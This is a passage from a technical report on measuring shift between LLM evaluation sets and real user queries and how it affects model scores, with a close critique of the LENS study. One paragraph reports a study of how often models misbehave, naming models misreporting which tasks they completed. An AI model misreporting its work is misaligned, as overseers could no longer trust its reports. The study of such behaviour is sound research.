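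MAUVE starts from the same embeddings but reduces them to histograms. Its developers built it to compare machine-written text with human text. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, give the calculation:

1. Embed the prompts from both sets and sort them all together into k clusters of similar prompts.
2. Calculate the share of each set that falls in each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q. A small constant added to every count keeps empty clusters from causing trouble.
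3. Blend the histograms in varying proportions: R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ running from 0 to 1.
4. For each blend, calculate how far P and Q are from it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖R) = sum of P × log(P/R) over the clusters. This is zero if the two histograms are equal.
5. Plot the points (exp(−c × KL(P‖R)), exp(−c × KL(Q‖R))), where c is a scaling constant, and take the area under the curve.

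The area is 1 if the histograms are identical. The score for completely different sets depends on c. If no cluster contains prompts from both sets, the points are (λ^c, (1 − λ)^c). With c = 1 they lie on a straight line and the area is 0.5, while with c = 5 the area is about 0.004. Depending on c, a MAUVE score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the sets have nothing in common or a good deal in common, so scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same settings. Pillutla and colleagues advise using the scores to compare sets, not as absolute values. They also recommend reporting the spread over several runs, because clustering starts from random positions.

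Sample size also affects the score, though sources differ on the direction. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021) relays an argument that clustering makes two sets look closer than they are, while a small sample makes them look further apart. Pillutla and colleagues found that with fewer than about 1,000 texts per set, scores tend to be too high, making the sets look closer, and fall as the sample grows. The constant added to every count may explain this, since in a small sample it makes both histograms flatter and therefore more alike. Either way, the developer should use the same sample size and number of clusters for every comparison, including the random splits.

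MAUVE is less reliable for short texts. Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 256 tokens and preferably 512, but the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M average about 70. They based this advice on distinguishing human from machine versions of similar text, which is probably harder than distinguishing cooking questions from coding questions. The narrow range for random WildChat samples suggests that MAUVE is stable enough for prompts, though it could still miss a subtle change in short ones.

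The delta-score measures whether new prompts are typical of the reference set. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, define the depth of a prompt as 2 minus its average cosine distance from the prompts in the reference set. Prompts near the centre of the set have high depth and outliers have low depth. The delta-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as deep as a random reference prompt:

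delta = Pr[ D(X, F) ≤ D(Y, F) ]

F is the reference set, X is a random prompt from it, Y is a random new prompt, and D is depth. The score is 0.5 if there is no shift and falls if the new prompts are mostly outliers. Seegmiller and Preum used this score to compare five human-written datasets with synthetic versions, and found a measurable shift in all five. This is a reason to run such a test on evaluation prompts written by a language model.

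They recommend samples of 500 texts. In a simulation with two sets whose true score was 0.41, estimates from samples of that size had a standard deviation of 0.009. But the formula they print for the significance test implies a standard deviation of 0.063 when there is no shift, so 0.41 would not be significant. The usual formula for the rank-sum test they use gives one twelfth of that variance, or a standard deviation of 0.018. Using random splits avoids relying on either formula.

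The delta-score can miss a very large shift. Suppose half the reference prompts are about coding and half about writing, and users then stop asking about writing. A coding prompt is close to half the reference set and far from the other half, and so is a writing prompt. Both have about the same depth, so the score stays near 0.5 even though half the reference prompts no longer match anything users ask. MAUVE or a classifier would detect this change.

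### Word overlap and perplexity

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares sequences of one to four words. For each length n, p_n is the share of sequences in one set that also occur in the other. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the first set is shorter:

BLEU = penalty × exp( (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) / 4 )

A word-overlap score needs no embedding model and finds copied text well, but it misses the similarity between "how do I cancel" and "ways to end my subscription". A single template that occurs in both sets can raise the score considerably. The score also varies a lot by chance. In Seegmiller and Preum's random WildChat samples, it averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the average of 0.49 for different groups of users is within the normal range. MAUVE separated the same groups clearly, averaging 0.61 for different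 groups and 0.96 for random samples.

Pillutla and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the embeddings in MAUVE with measures of shared word sequences. The scores ranked text generators only weakly and unreliably, and the gaps between generators were often smaller than the variation between runs.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −average of log p(token given the tokens before it) )

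The developer trains a model on the reference prompts and calculates its perplexity on the new ones. If users start asking about something unfamiliar, perplexity should rise. But Seegmiller and Preum found that perplexity barely distinguished shifted samples from random ones, and showed no more difference between groups of users than between random samples. They suspect that pretraining had already exposed the models to so much text that little in the new prompts was hard to predict.

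A shift can also lower perplexity. If users move from unusual technical questions to short, common ones, the new prompts are easier to predict. A change in either direction is therefore worth investigating.

### Comparing the tests

Rabanser and colleagues compared many combinations of representation and test on two collections of small images. They altered the test images in ways that ranged from faint noise to large rotations, and also removed examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%, by the number of images from the shifted set:

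| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from an existing image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Labels from the same kind of classifier, chi-squared test | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to identify the source | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |

The best method took the probabilities that an existing classifier assigned to each class and tested each class separately for a change, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Because this meant running several tests, Rabanser and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of classes. Despite this strict correction, the separate tests did about as well as MMD, which tests all the classes together.

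For user queries, the closest equivalent is a model that assigns each prompt a probability for every task type. Given the gap between the first two rows, it may be better to keep those probabilities than to record only the most likely label. This inference is tentative because Rabanser and colleagues did not test any text and named language as a topic for future work.

The source classifier did much better in one of the few comparisons that used text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether various methods could tell papers on one subject from papers on another, all from one machine-learning conference. With 138 to 394 held-out examples, their classifier detected all five differences in every trial, while the standard form of MMD detected them in 88% to 100% of trials. When both samples came from the same subject, the classifier raised a false alarm in only 0.2% of trials.

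The two results are compatible because differences between whole research subjects are large, whereas many of the image shifts were slight or affected only a tenth of the images. A classifier works well for finding a large difference between an evaluation set and user queries with a few hundred prompts, but finding a small or partial shift takes thousands.

A chi-squared test on task labels and a source classifier are a sensible pair for a first comparison because both identify the prompts responsible for the shift. MAUVE is more useful for tracking trends. Little evidence supports relying on perplexity or BLEU alone.

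### Describing the shift in words

A developer can't act on a low p-value without knowing what changed. The easiest way to find out is to read the prompts that the source classifier assigned most confidently to the new set. Rabanser and colleagues did this with the standard MNIST training and test sets, which their tests had unexpectedly flagged as different. Many of the images the classifier picked out were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

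Seegmiller and Preum paired typical WildChat prompts from one period, user group or region with prompts from another that were least typical of the first. They read 90 of these pairs. Later prompts tended to be longer and have more instructions about format, and heavy users tended to send variations of the same template. Picking extreme examples makes contrasts easy to see but exaggerates them, so the pairs can be used to form hypotheses but not to measure how common each change is.

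A language model can do much of the reading. The developer gives it a sample from each set and asks for short descriptions that fit one set better than the other, such as "asks for the answer as a table". A model can find such differences even between two random samples, so the developer needs to test each description on prompts the model did not use to write it. A person or another model labels 400 new prompts from each set by whether the description fits. If it fits 18% of user queries and 9% of evaluation prompts, the gap is nearly four standard errors. With 20 candidate descriptions, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.25%, and this description would still pass.

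This approach gives a product team a sentence it can understand and a share it can track. But the model may never generate the description that matters, especially if the change is in something it handles badly, such as a dialect. Labelling errors also carry over to the shares.

Several older tools addressed the same need, including one presented in *DriftWatch* (Jang, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2024). It detects drift in text and then picks out representative examples, without needing anyone to label the data first. The tool was meant to save money for companies that have to retrain a model on new kinds of text, by letting them pay people to label only the selected examples instead of everything that has drifted. Language models have since made labelling cheaper, but a small, representative selection is still useful when the labels require an expert.

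Other tools explain a shift at different levels. *DetAIL*, by Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues (2024), explains it for single sentences and for the whole dataset, so that a team can retrain when the data change instead of on a fixed schedule. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2024) introduces DriftLens, which compares embeddings for each label that a classifier assigns and returns examples of the drift. DriftLens outperformed earlier detection methods in 15 of 17 cases. These tests used classifiers, however, and a general assistant has no fixed set of output labels to compare.

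### False alarms

A single comparison at a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A team that repeats it every week for a year can expect 2.6 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 93% if the tests are independent. Testing many properties at once produces even more false alarms. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) reports that the monitoring tool Evidently AI uses a default threshold of 0.05, which users can change. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) warn that sending an alert for every property that drifts produces many false alarms.

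Dividing the threshold by the number of tests keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but makes each test less sensitive. For 52 weekly tests, the threshold is about 0.1%. With 1,000 held-out prompts, the power formula above gives a 76% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 56%, down from 98%, and only a 3% chance of detecting 52%, down from 35%. Establishing such a strict threshold also takes more than 1,000 random splits. A less demanding option is to keep the 5% threshold and repeat any significant comparison with fresh samples of both sets before acting on it.

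Weekly cycles cause alarms even when users' habits have not changed. If people use an assistant for work from Monday to Friday and for homework on Sunday, a reference sample from weekdays will differ from every Sunday's queries. Comparing whole weeks avoids this. The no-shift range for monitoring should come from comparing ordinary past weeks with one another, so that it includes the usual variation between them. Random splits of one month's queries miss that variation, because both halves contain the same mixture of days. School terms and holidays may require a comparison with the same weeks of the previous year.

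Templated traffic is harder to deal with because it can make a narrow change look broad. If one customer's script supplies 100 of 1,000 sampled queries, a classifier can learn to recognise the template and detect a shift in traffic even though most users' queries haven't changed. Rerunning the test with only one query per account helps show whether the change is broad. The full sample still gives the right shares for estimating total use.

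Even without scripts, several prompts from the same person carry less information than the same number from different people. If each account supplies five prompts, and the classifier's successes within an account have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of its accuracy is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and 1,000 prompts are only as informative as about 333 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.7 points, so an accuracy of 56% is only 2.2 standard errors above chance. The developer should also put all of an account's prompts in either the training part or the held-out part. Otherwise the classifier can recognise an individual's style and appear to have found a general shift.

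Changing the embedding model can make a test show a shift that isn't there or hide a real one. Seegmiller and Preum took their embeddings from the models they were studying. For the same comparisons over time, the average delta-score was 0.50 with Llama 3 8B, which indicates no shift, but 0.42 and 0.40 with two sizes of Qwen2.5. A team that takes embeddings from its own product would change the embedding model with every release. It is better to keep one embedding model for monitoring, and to re-embed the reference sample and recalculate the no-shift range whenever that model has to change.

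Statistical tests can detect a real shift that does not harm a model's performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. User queries often change in this way. During a World Cup, many people ask about football, and a source classifier will easily detect the change from the players' names, but a model that summarises match reports well in June will probably still do so in July.

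To find out whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues labelled the examples that the source classifier assigned most confidently to the new set and measured accuracy on them. This quick check needs few labels, but it does not estimate average accuracy for all users, because the selected examples are the most unusual ones.

### Missed shifts

A test can also miss an important change, most obviously when the change affects only a small group. When only 10% of the images were altered, Rabanser and colleagues' best method detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. If a hospital starts using a general assistant and supplies 1% of its queries, a test on all the traffic will probably miss the change. The developer can test important groups separately, but running more tests produces more false alarms.

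The choice of representation can hide a shift completely. Task labels do not show a change of language, and embeddings of the first message do not show that conversations have grown longer. Averages of word embeddings ignore word order, as Pillutla and colleagues confirmed by shuffling the words of a text. Using two very different representations, such as task labels and whole-text embeddings, makes a shift less likely to go undetected.

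Concept shift leaves the prompts unchanged, as in the library example, so no statistic in this section can detect it. This holds even if a tool has "concept drift" in its name, since some authors use that term for any change in the data. Detecting a change in what counts as a good answer requires information about the answers, from complaints, corrections, or an expert who regularly checks the reference answers to common questions. These checks have to run on a schedule because an alarm based on prompts can't show when they are needed.

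## Estimating what a shift does to performance

A shift can lower a model's score, raise it or leave it unchanged. If the model stays the same, a developer can often estimate the effect from scores they already have. Testing whether different training data would serve users better takes more work, because it requires training a second model and comparing the two models' answers.

### Reweighting an evaluation score

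In the earlier example, a model scored 83 on an evaluation set that contained mostly coding and factual questions. The score fell to 72 when the three kinds of prompt had the same shares as in use. A developer can get the same result by giving every evaluation prompt a weight:

weight = share in use / share in evaluation

For an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts, the weights are:

| Kind of query | Evaluation prompts | Share in evaluation | Share in use | Weight | Score |
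|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 90 |
| Factual questions | 400 | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 80 |
| Writing | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 60 |

The weighted average is (500 × 0.4 × 90 + 400 × 0.75 × 80 + 100 × 5 × 60) / 1,000 = 72. One writing prompt now counts as much as 12.5 coding prompts.

The new score is less precise than the old one because half of it depends on only 100 prompts. Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

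effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 500 × 0.16 + 400 × 0.5625 + 100 × 25 = 2,805. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,805, or about 357. If scores vary equally within each kind of prompt, the weighted score is only as precise as an average over 357 equally weighted prompts. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error grows from ±1.9 to ±3.1 points.

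Writing prompts account for 2,500 of the 2,805 in the sum of squared weights, so adding more of them helps most. Adding 400 writing prompts raises the effective sample size from 357 to 1,242, while adding 500 coding prompts raises it only to 362.

Some researchers divide the effective sample size by the number of prompts. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) explains that a value of 0.5 then means only half the examples effectively influence the average. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) weights benchmark questions to compare how well language models judge their own confidence, and it treats values below 0.5 as a warning. The median over its 120 comparisons was 0.90, and five fell below 0.5, the lowest at 0.14. The example's value of 0.36 would also be a warning.

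Weights based on labels become impractical when there are many labels. Ten tasks, three lengths and five languages make 150 combinations, and most would contain only a few evaluation prompts. A source classifier, like the one used to test for a shift, can supply the weights instead. If it was trained on equal numbers from each source and gives an evaluation prompt an 80% chance of being a user query, the prompt's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. But a classifier that separates the sources almost perfectly gives nearly every evaluation prompt a weight close to zero, which makes the effective sample size very small. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) instead trains a separate model on the prompts from each of two code benchmarks. It uses the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to each prompt to predict a language model's score on the second benchmark from its results on the first.

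A developer who doesn't know the mix of user queries can try several. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) points out that no single mix is right for every application, and tests benchmarks under a range of weights. Suppose writing makes up between 40% and 60% of user queries in the example, and coding and factual questions keep their ratio of two to three. The overall score is then 74 with 40% writing and 70 with 60%. If both scores would lead to the same decision, the developer doesn't need to measure the mix more exactly.

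### When reweighting is not enough

Reweighting can't account for a kind of query that is missing from the evaluation set, because there is no score to reweight. If a tenth of user queries ask for translations but the evaluation set contains none, a model that averages 72 out of 100 on all other queries could have an overall score anywhere from 65 to 75. Narrowing that range requires scoring the model's answers to some translation prompts.

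Reweighting by task overestimates performance when users' prompts are harder than the evaluation prompts for the same task. In the example, reweighting gives 72, but the true score in use was 67 because users' writing requests were harder than those in the evaluation set. If they are harder because they are longer, and the evaluation set includes some long ones, the developer can split the writing prompts by length and reweight again. Otherwise, the developer has to collect and score real requests. If the right answers have changed, the developer also needs new reference answers.

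The right response to a drop in accuracy depends on its cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that predicted whether people had a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data would predict the drop. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, the developer needs employment outcomes from Maryland. If Maryland has many people of a kind that is rare in West Virginia, the developer needs data on those people.

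An OpenAI study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), gives an idea of how much it can matter when an evaluation set lacks some kinds of query. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 old public conversations from WildChat and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour in these replies with the same models' rates in ChatGPT. For three of the models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Errors were far larger for six categories connected with agentic work, such as misreporting which tasks the model had completed. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind, so reweighting it would probably not have helped much. The study measured how often models misbehave, and a shift may affect that differently from the quality of ordinary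 answers.

Not everything needs new labels. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, scoring answers to 200 real writing requests estimates the average writing score to within about 4 points. Writing is half of use, so this contributes about 2 points to the overall score's margin of error.

A language model can judge the answers, but the developer has to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones on a set of answers that people have checked. If it accepts 55% of the answers to user queries, the estimated accuracy is (55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this type of correction remains unbiased when the evaluated model's accuracy differs between the checked answers and the new ones, while corrections that assume equal accuracy become biased. It still requires the judge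 to make each kind of mistake at the same rate on both sets, so people should check some of the new answers too.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Several methods try to avoid new labels, and one of them uses the model's confidence instead. Suppose a model answers 80% of the evaluation prompts correctly, and its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 80% of them. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 72% of user queries, the method estimates its accuracy on those queries at 72%.

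Other methods estimate performance from agreement between models, or from a model's prediction of its own performance, as in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025). *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a predictor on the accuracies of many earlier models under many shifts, then applies it to a new model.

All such methods need assumptions, as *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) emphasises. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these methods commonly assume that the right answer to a given input has not changed. The confidence method also assumes that a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to the same accuracy on both sets of prompts. If users start asking questions with false premises and the model confidently accepts them, the estimate will stay high while accuracy falls.

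In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that estimates based only on a model's own outputs track its true performance less well after a shift, because the shift amplifies the model's biases. They got better estimates by also using the predictions of a second, general-purpose model. Their work is not specific to language models.

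The evidence for language models is mixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's confidence using agreement instead of correct answers. On test questions in different languages from those used for the adjustment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. However, one variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities on different mathematics problems. A method that does well on an evaluation set therefore may not work on user queries.

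A gap of 0.08 could also make an estimate of overall accuracy wrong by up to 8 percentage points. That error is too large for a developer trying to detect a 5-point loss, like the one from harder writing prompts. Label-free estimates are more useful for choosing which user queries a person should check.

### How the LENS study compared training populations

The methods above estimate how a shift affects one fixed model. Seegmiller and Preum instead varied the training data in their study, LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift), published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

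They started with 479,000 English conversations from WildChat. From each they kept only the user's first message and the OpenAI model's reply, and they removed repeated prompts. They then divided the conversations in three ways:

| Division | Populations | Training prompts per model | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 periods of equal size, April 2023 to May 2024 | 10,000 | 64 |
| User group | 8 groups, by when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day | 10,000 | 56 |
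| Place | 9 cities and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo | 5,000 | 72 |

Each of the 192 settings pairs a training population with a different target population. In the New York–California setting, for example, one model is trained on New Yorkers' prompts and a second, which Seegmiller and Preum call the oracle, is trained on Californians' prompts. Both start from the same base model and answer the same 100 prompts from other Californian conversations.

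GPT-4o compared the two answers to each prompt and chose the better one or declared a tie, following judging instructions from *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the data. The loss rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the oracle's answer.

Seegmiller and Preum repeated this with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B as base models, for a total of 57,600 comparisons. They tuned each model with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Their figure of 4.68 million training prompts counts each training set once for every setting and base model that uses it. The 27 distinct training sets contained 225,000 prompts.

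### What LENS found

The table gives averages over the three base models. MAUVE measures how similar the training prompts were to the target population's prompts, and a score of 1 means they were alike.

| Division | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

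The outcomes add up to only 97% or 98%, possibly because some of GPT-4o's replies contained no usable verdict.

All three divisions produced clear shifts in the prompts. The delta-score, which measures how typical the new prompts are of the old ones, ranks the divisions in the same order as MAUVE. The division by place shows by far the largest shift, although language identification errors may have contributed. Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English, but one of the Paris prompts they print is in French.

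Loss rates were similar for all three base models, so moving from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not remove the effect.

### Reading the loss rates

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)", but 73% is the average loss rate over the three divisions, not a 73% drop in accuracy or quality. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of their comparisons with each other. The loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse an answer was. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would have a loss rate of 100%, even if users barely noticed the difference.

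For shifts over time, the oracle's lead was only about seven percentage points. The model with older training data won 46% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The lead was 4 points with Llama and about 9 with each Qwen model.

The order of the answers could account for some of this lead. Language models acting as judges sometimes favour the first or second answer, and Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o to ignore the order but do not describe swapping the answers. However, a constant preference for one position would not explain why the loss rate tended to rise as the training data got older. Time probably has a real effect, but it is modest in this comparison.

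The design may understate that effect, because the time oracle was trained on all periods up to and including the target period rather than only on the latest prompts. In one setting, a model tuned on the first four periods was compared with an oracle tuned on the first eight, using prompts from the eighth. Half the oracle's training prompts came from the same four periods as the other model's, and only an eighth came from the target period. The model tuned on four periods still lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%, though the margin of error is wide with only 100 prompts.

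The three divisions fall in a different order by MAUVE score than by harm. User groups differed less than time periods by this measure, but their loss rate was about twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time periods, but their loss rate was 77%, compared with 44% for time periods.

The difference between the oracles probably explains part of this. The oracle for a place or user group was trained only on data from that population, while the time oracle was trained on many of the same periods as the model it was compared with. Seegmiller and Preum found that shift and loss often increased together within a division, but a developer can't use their results to convert a MAUVE score into an expected loss, especially for a different kind of shift.

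### Why did the other models almost never win?

Win rates of 1% or 2% are surprisingly low for two versions of one base model. Many requests, such as fixing a program or outlining an essay, don't depend on where the user lives, so a model tuned on New Yorkers' prompts should win about as often on them as one tuned on Californians' prompts.

The loss rates for user groups also varied little across settings, with a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points depending on the base model. With 100 test prompts, chance alone would produce about 3 points. The shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.19 in MAUVE. If the difference between groups had caused the losses, we would expect noticeably smaller losses for similar groups.

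Differences in quality between the training sets cannot explain this pattern. Seegmiller and Preum drew one training sample from each group and place, so the same model was apparently the oracle on its own population's prompts and the competitor on other populations' prompts. A model that had learned to write longer answers, for example, might get higher ratings from the judge on all prompts, but it would not win almost every comparison on its own population's prompts and lose almost every one on the rest.

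Near-copies of the test prompts in the training data could give a model this kind of home advantage. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts and kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but they do not describe removing prompts that differ by only a few words. WildChat contains many such near-copies. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that over a third of WildChat's English conversations involve fiction, much of it from a small number of very active users. One user submitted more than 30 versions of a story about the same time-travelling news editor over several days.

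If a random split put half of those versions in the oracle's training set and some of the rest in the test, the oracle would have been trained on almost the same prompts, along with OpenAI's replies to them. This would give it a real advantage, but one that reflected one person's hobby more than the needs of people in that person's state. The prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print give some reason to suspect this. Two from Pennsylvania each ask for a script about American college sport, and two from Massachusetts each ask for a vividly detailed story.

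Near-copies are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They should matter most for heavy users and much less for light users, whose prompts Seegmiller and Preum describe as more varied, yet the loss rate was high almost everywhere. A fixed order of answers cannot be the whole explanation either, if the judging was the same throughout, because the time comparisons came out nearly even. The following questions could settle the matter:

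- How many test prompts have a near-copy in the oracle's training data, and what is the loss rate without them?
- What happens if all the prompts from one internet address go into either training or testing?
- Did GPT-4o judge each pair of answers in both orders?
- Did both models generate their answers with the same prompt format and length limit?
- What is the loss rate between two models tuned on separate random samples from the same population?

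Seegmiller and Preum measured MAUVE between random samples but report no head-to-head comparison between models tuned on them. That comparison would provide a baseline. If a model tuned on one random sample also lost 80% of the time to a model tuned on another, something other than the difference between populations would be causing the losses.

No one could yet check this from the published materials. In early May 2026, the code repository for Seegmiller and Preum (2026), *pkseeg/lens*, contained a short description and the words "Code TBD". In the paper, they promise spreadsheets with the results for every setting, but in June its conference page listed only the paper and a checklist. Until someone answers these questions, the figures for user groups and places are weak evidence of how much a mismatch in training data lowers performance.

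### Which models and users the results cover

LENS studies training data for fairly small models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 examples. A frontier model gets far more varied training, so a gap in one set of prompts probably affects it less. Seegmiller and Preum did not test a frontier model or a mismatched evaluation set. Their results apply best to a company that tunes a small model on its own users' prompts and then gains a new group of users.

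WildChat's users are unusual too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By late summer 2024, simple factual lookups made up about 49% of tasks in Copilot and 17% in WildChat, while text generation made up about 12% in Copilot and 55% in WildChat. Both LENS and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* had to identify WildChat users by their internet addresses. Several people can share an address, and one person can have many, so LENS's user groups are approximate.

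Hicke and Tomlinson found much smaller differences between light and heavy users in WildChat than in Copilot. This is more consistent with the fairly high MAUVE score for LENS's user groups than with their 87% loss rate. The comparison is rough because Hicke and Tomlinson grouped users by number of active days, while Seegmiller and Preum grouped them by prompts per day and by when they first appeared.

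A company can run the missing baseline on its own data. It would tune copies of one base model on three equal-sized samples, two separate random ones from its current users and one from the new group. Before testing, it would remove near-duplicates and keep each account's prompts in a single set. The three models would then answer new prompts from current users, and a judge would compare each pair of answers in both orders. The difference between the two models tuned on current users shows how much results vary without a shift, and any further loss by the third model estimates how much the mismatch lowers performance. In LENS, one tuning run took about two hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

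## How quickly evaluation data go out of date

An evaluation set that matches user queries when a developer collects it may stop matching them later, and some of its reference answers will become wrong. How soon this matters depends heavily on the task.

### Earlier work on drift over time

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already measuring how much worse language models do on text written after their training data. For *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of news or scientific abstracts. One model in each pair saw nothing later than September 2017, while the other's training data included text from 2018 and 2019. On other articles from those two years, the model with older data had a perplexity 6% to 16% higher, and the gap was wider for later articles. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, as a small model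 trained on recent text could outperform one 60% larger trained without it.

In *Time Waits for No One!*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks, using training examples from different years. Over five years, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false positives into a score out of 100) fell by as little as 1 point for predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, where people praise a meal in much the same words every year. It fell by as much as 40 points for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet. Political topics change with the news, and the balance of the tweets also changed, from more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015 to the reverse by 2020.

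Luu and colleagues found that further pretraining on text from the target years helped much less than tuning on labelled examples from those years. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for social media, where models did worse on later posts whether or not their pretraining text covered that period. But *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) reports that on some tasks pretrained models did not get worse over time, although retraining on recent data still gave the best performance.

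### How web text changes

Thomas and colleagues examined three large collections of web pages used for pretraining, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics moved steadily away from that of 2013. Some of the change reflects how Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, gathers pages. The sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when the archive began to cover many more sites. Machine-written text may have contributed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but these trends began years earlier.

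To find out whether these changes affect a model, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection. They then measured each model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on text from every year:

excess loss = loss on year t after training on year s − loss on year t after training on year t

The subtraction is necessary because text from some years is harder for any model to predict. Excess loss grew with the gap between the training and test years. It was also larger when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on later text, as happens in deployment, than in the reverse case.

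### Old scores predict less well than recent ones

In their main experiment, Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 datasets whose items carry dates. Six Qwen3 models are counted twice in the 19, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The tasks include answering questions about biomedical papers, classifying patents, and naming the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability. Each model stays fixed, so its score changes from year to year only because the items change.

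They used each model's score on one year's items to predict its score on a later year's. Errors were smallest with one-year-old items and grew with each additional year. Errors also grew with age for monthly scores, with no age at which the scores suddenly became useless. The largest errors grew most, with the 90th percentile rising by 2.5 percentage points between one-month-old and 48-month-old items.

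Coding problems went out of date much faster. Thomas and colleagues used the published results of 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems. The problems dated from May 2023 to April 2025. On average, a score on month-old problems differed from the next month's score by 8.2 points, while a score on year-old problems differed from it by 18.7.

Scores can also rise with time. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on questions about later news articles but worse at identifying which paper a later scientific passage cites. The models had to choose among all the papers that the source paper cites, so longer reference lists, rather than newer science, could explain the decline.

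### Forecasting the next score

A benchmark normally averages all its items, whatever their dates. When that average is used to predict the next period's score, a 10-year-old item counts as much as one from last month. Thomas and colleagues compared the average with several forecasting methods. Two invented examples can illustrate the comparison. Model A scores 80, 78, 77, 73 and 72 on queries from five successive years, then 70 in the sixth. Model B scores 75, 77, 74, 76 and 73 over the same five years, then 75 in the sixth.

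The simplest forecast repeats the latest score, which gives 72 for model A. Exponential smoothing keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new score:

new level = α × newest score + (1 − α) × old level

With α = 0.5 and the first score as the starting level, model A's level goes from 80 to 79, 78, 75.5 and 73.75, and the last value is the forecast. The forecast is close to the latest score when α is near 1 and depends mostly on older scores when α is near 0. A developer can choose α by forecasting each past year from the years before it and keeping the value that gives the smallest errors.

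A linear trend is a straight line fitted to the scores and extended beyond them. Model A's line falls by 2.1 points a year and reaches 69.7 in the sixth year.

| Method | Forecast for A | Error (actual score 70) | Forecast for B | Error (actual score 75) |
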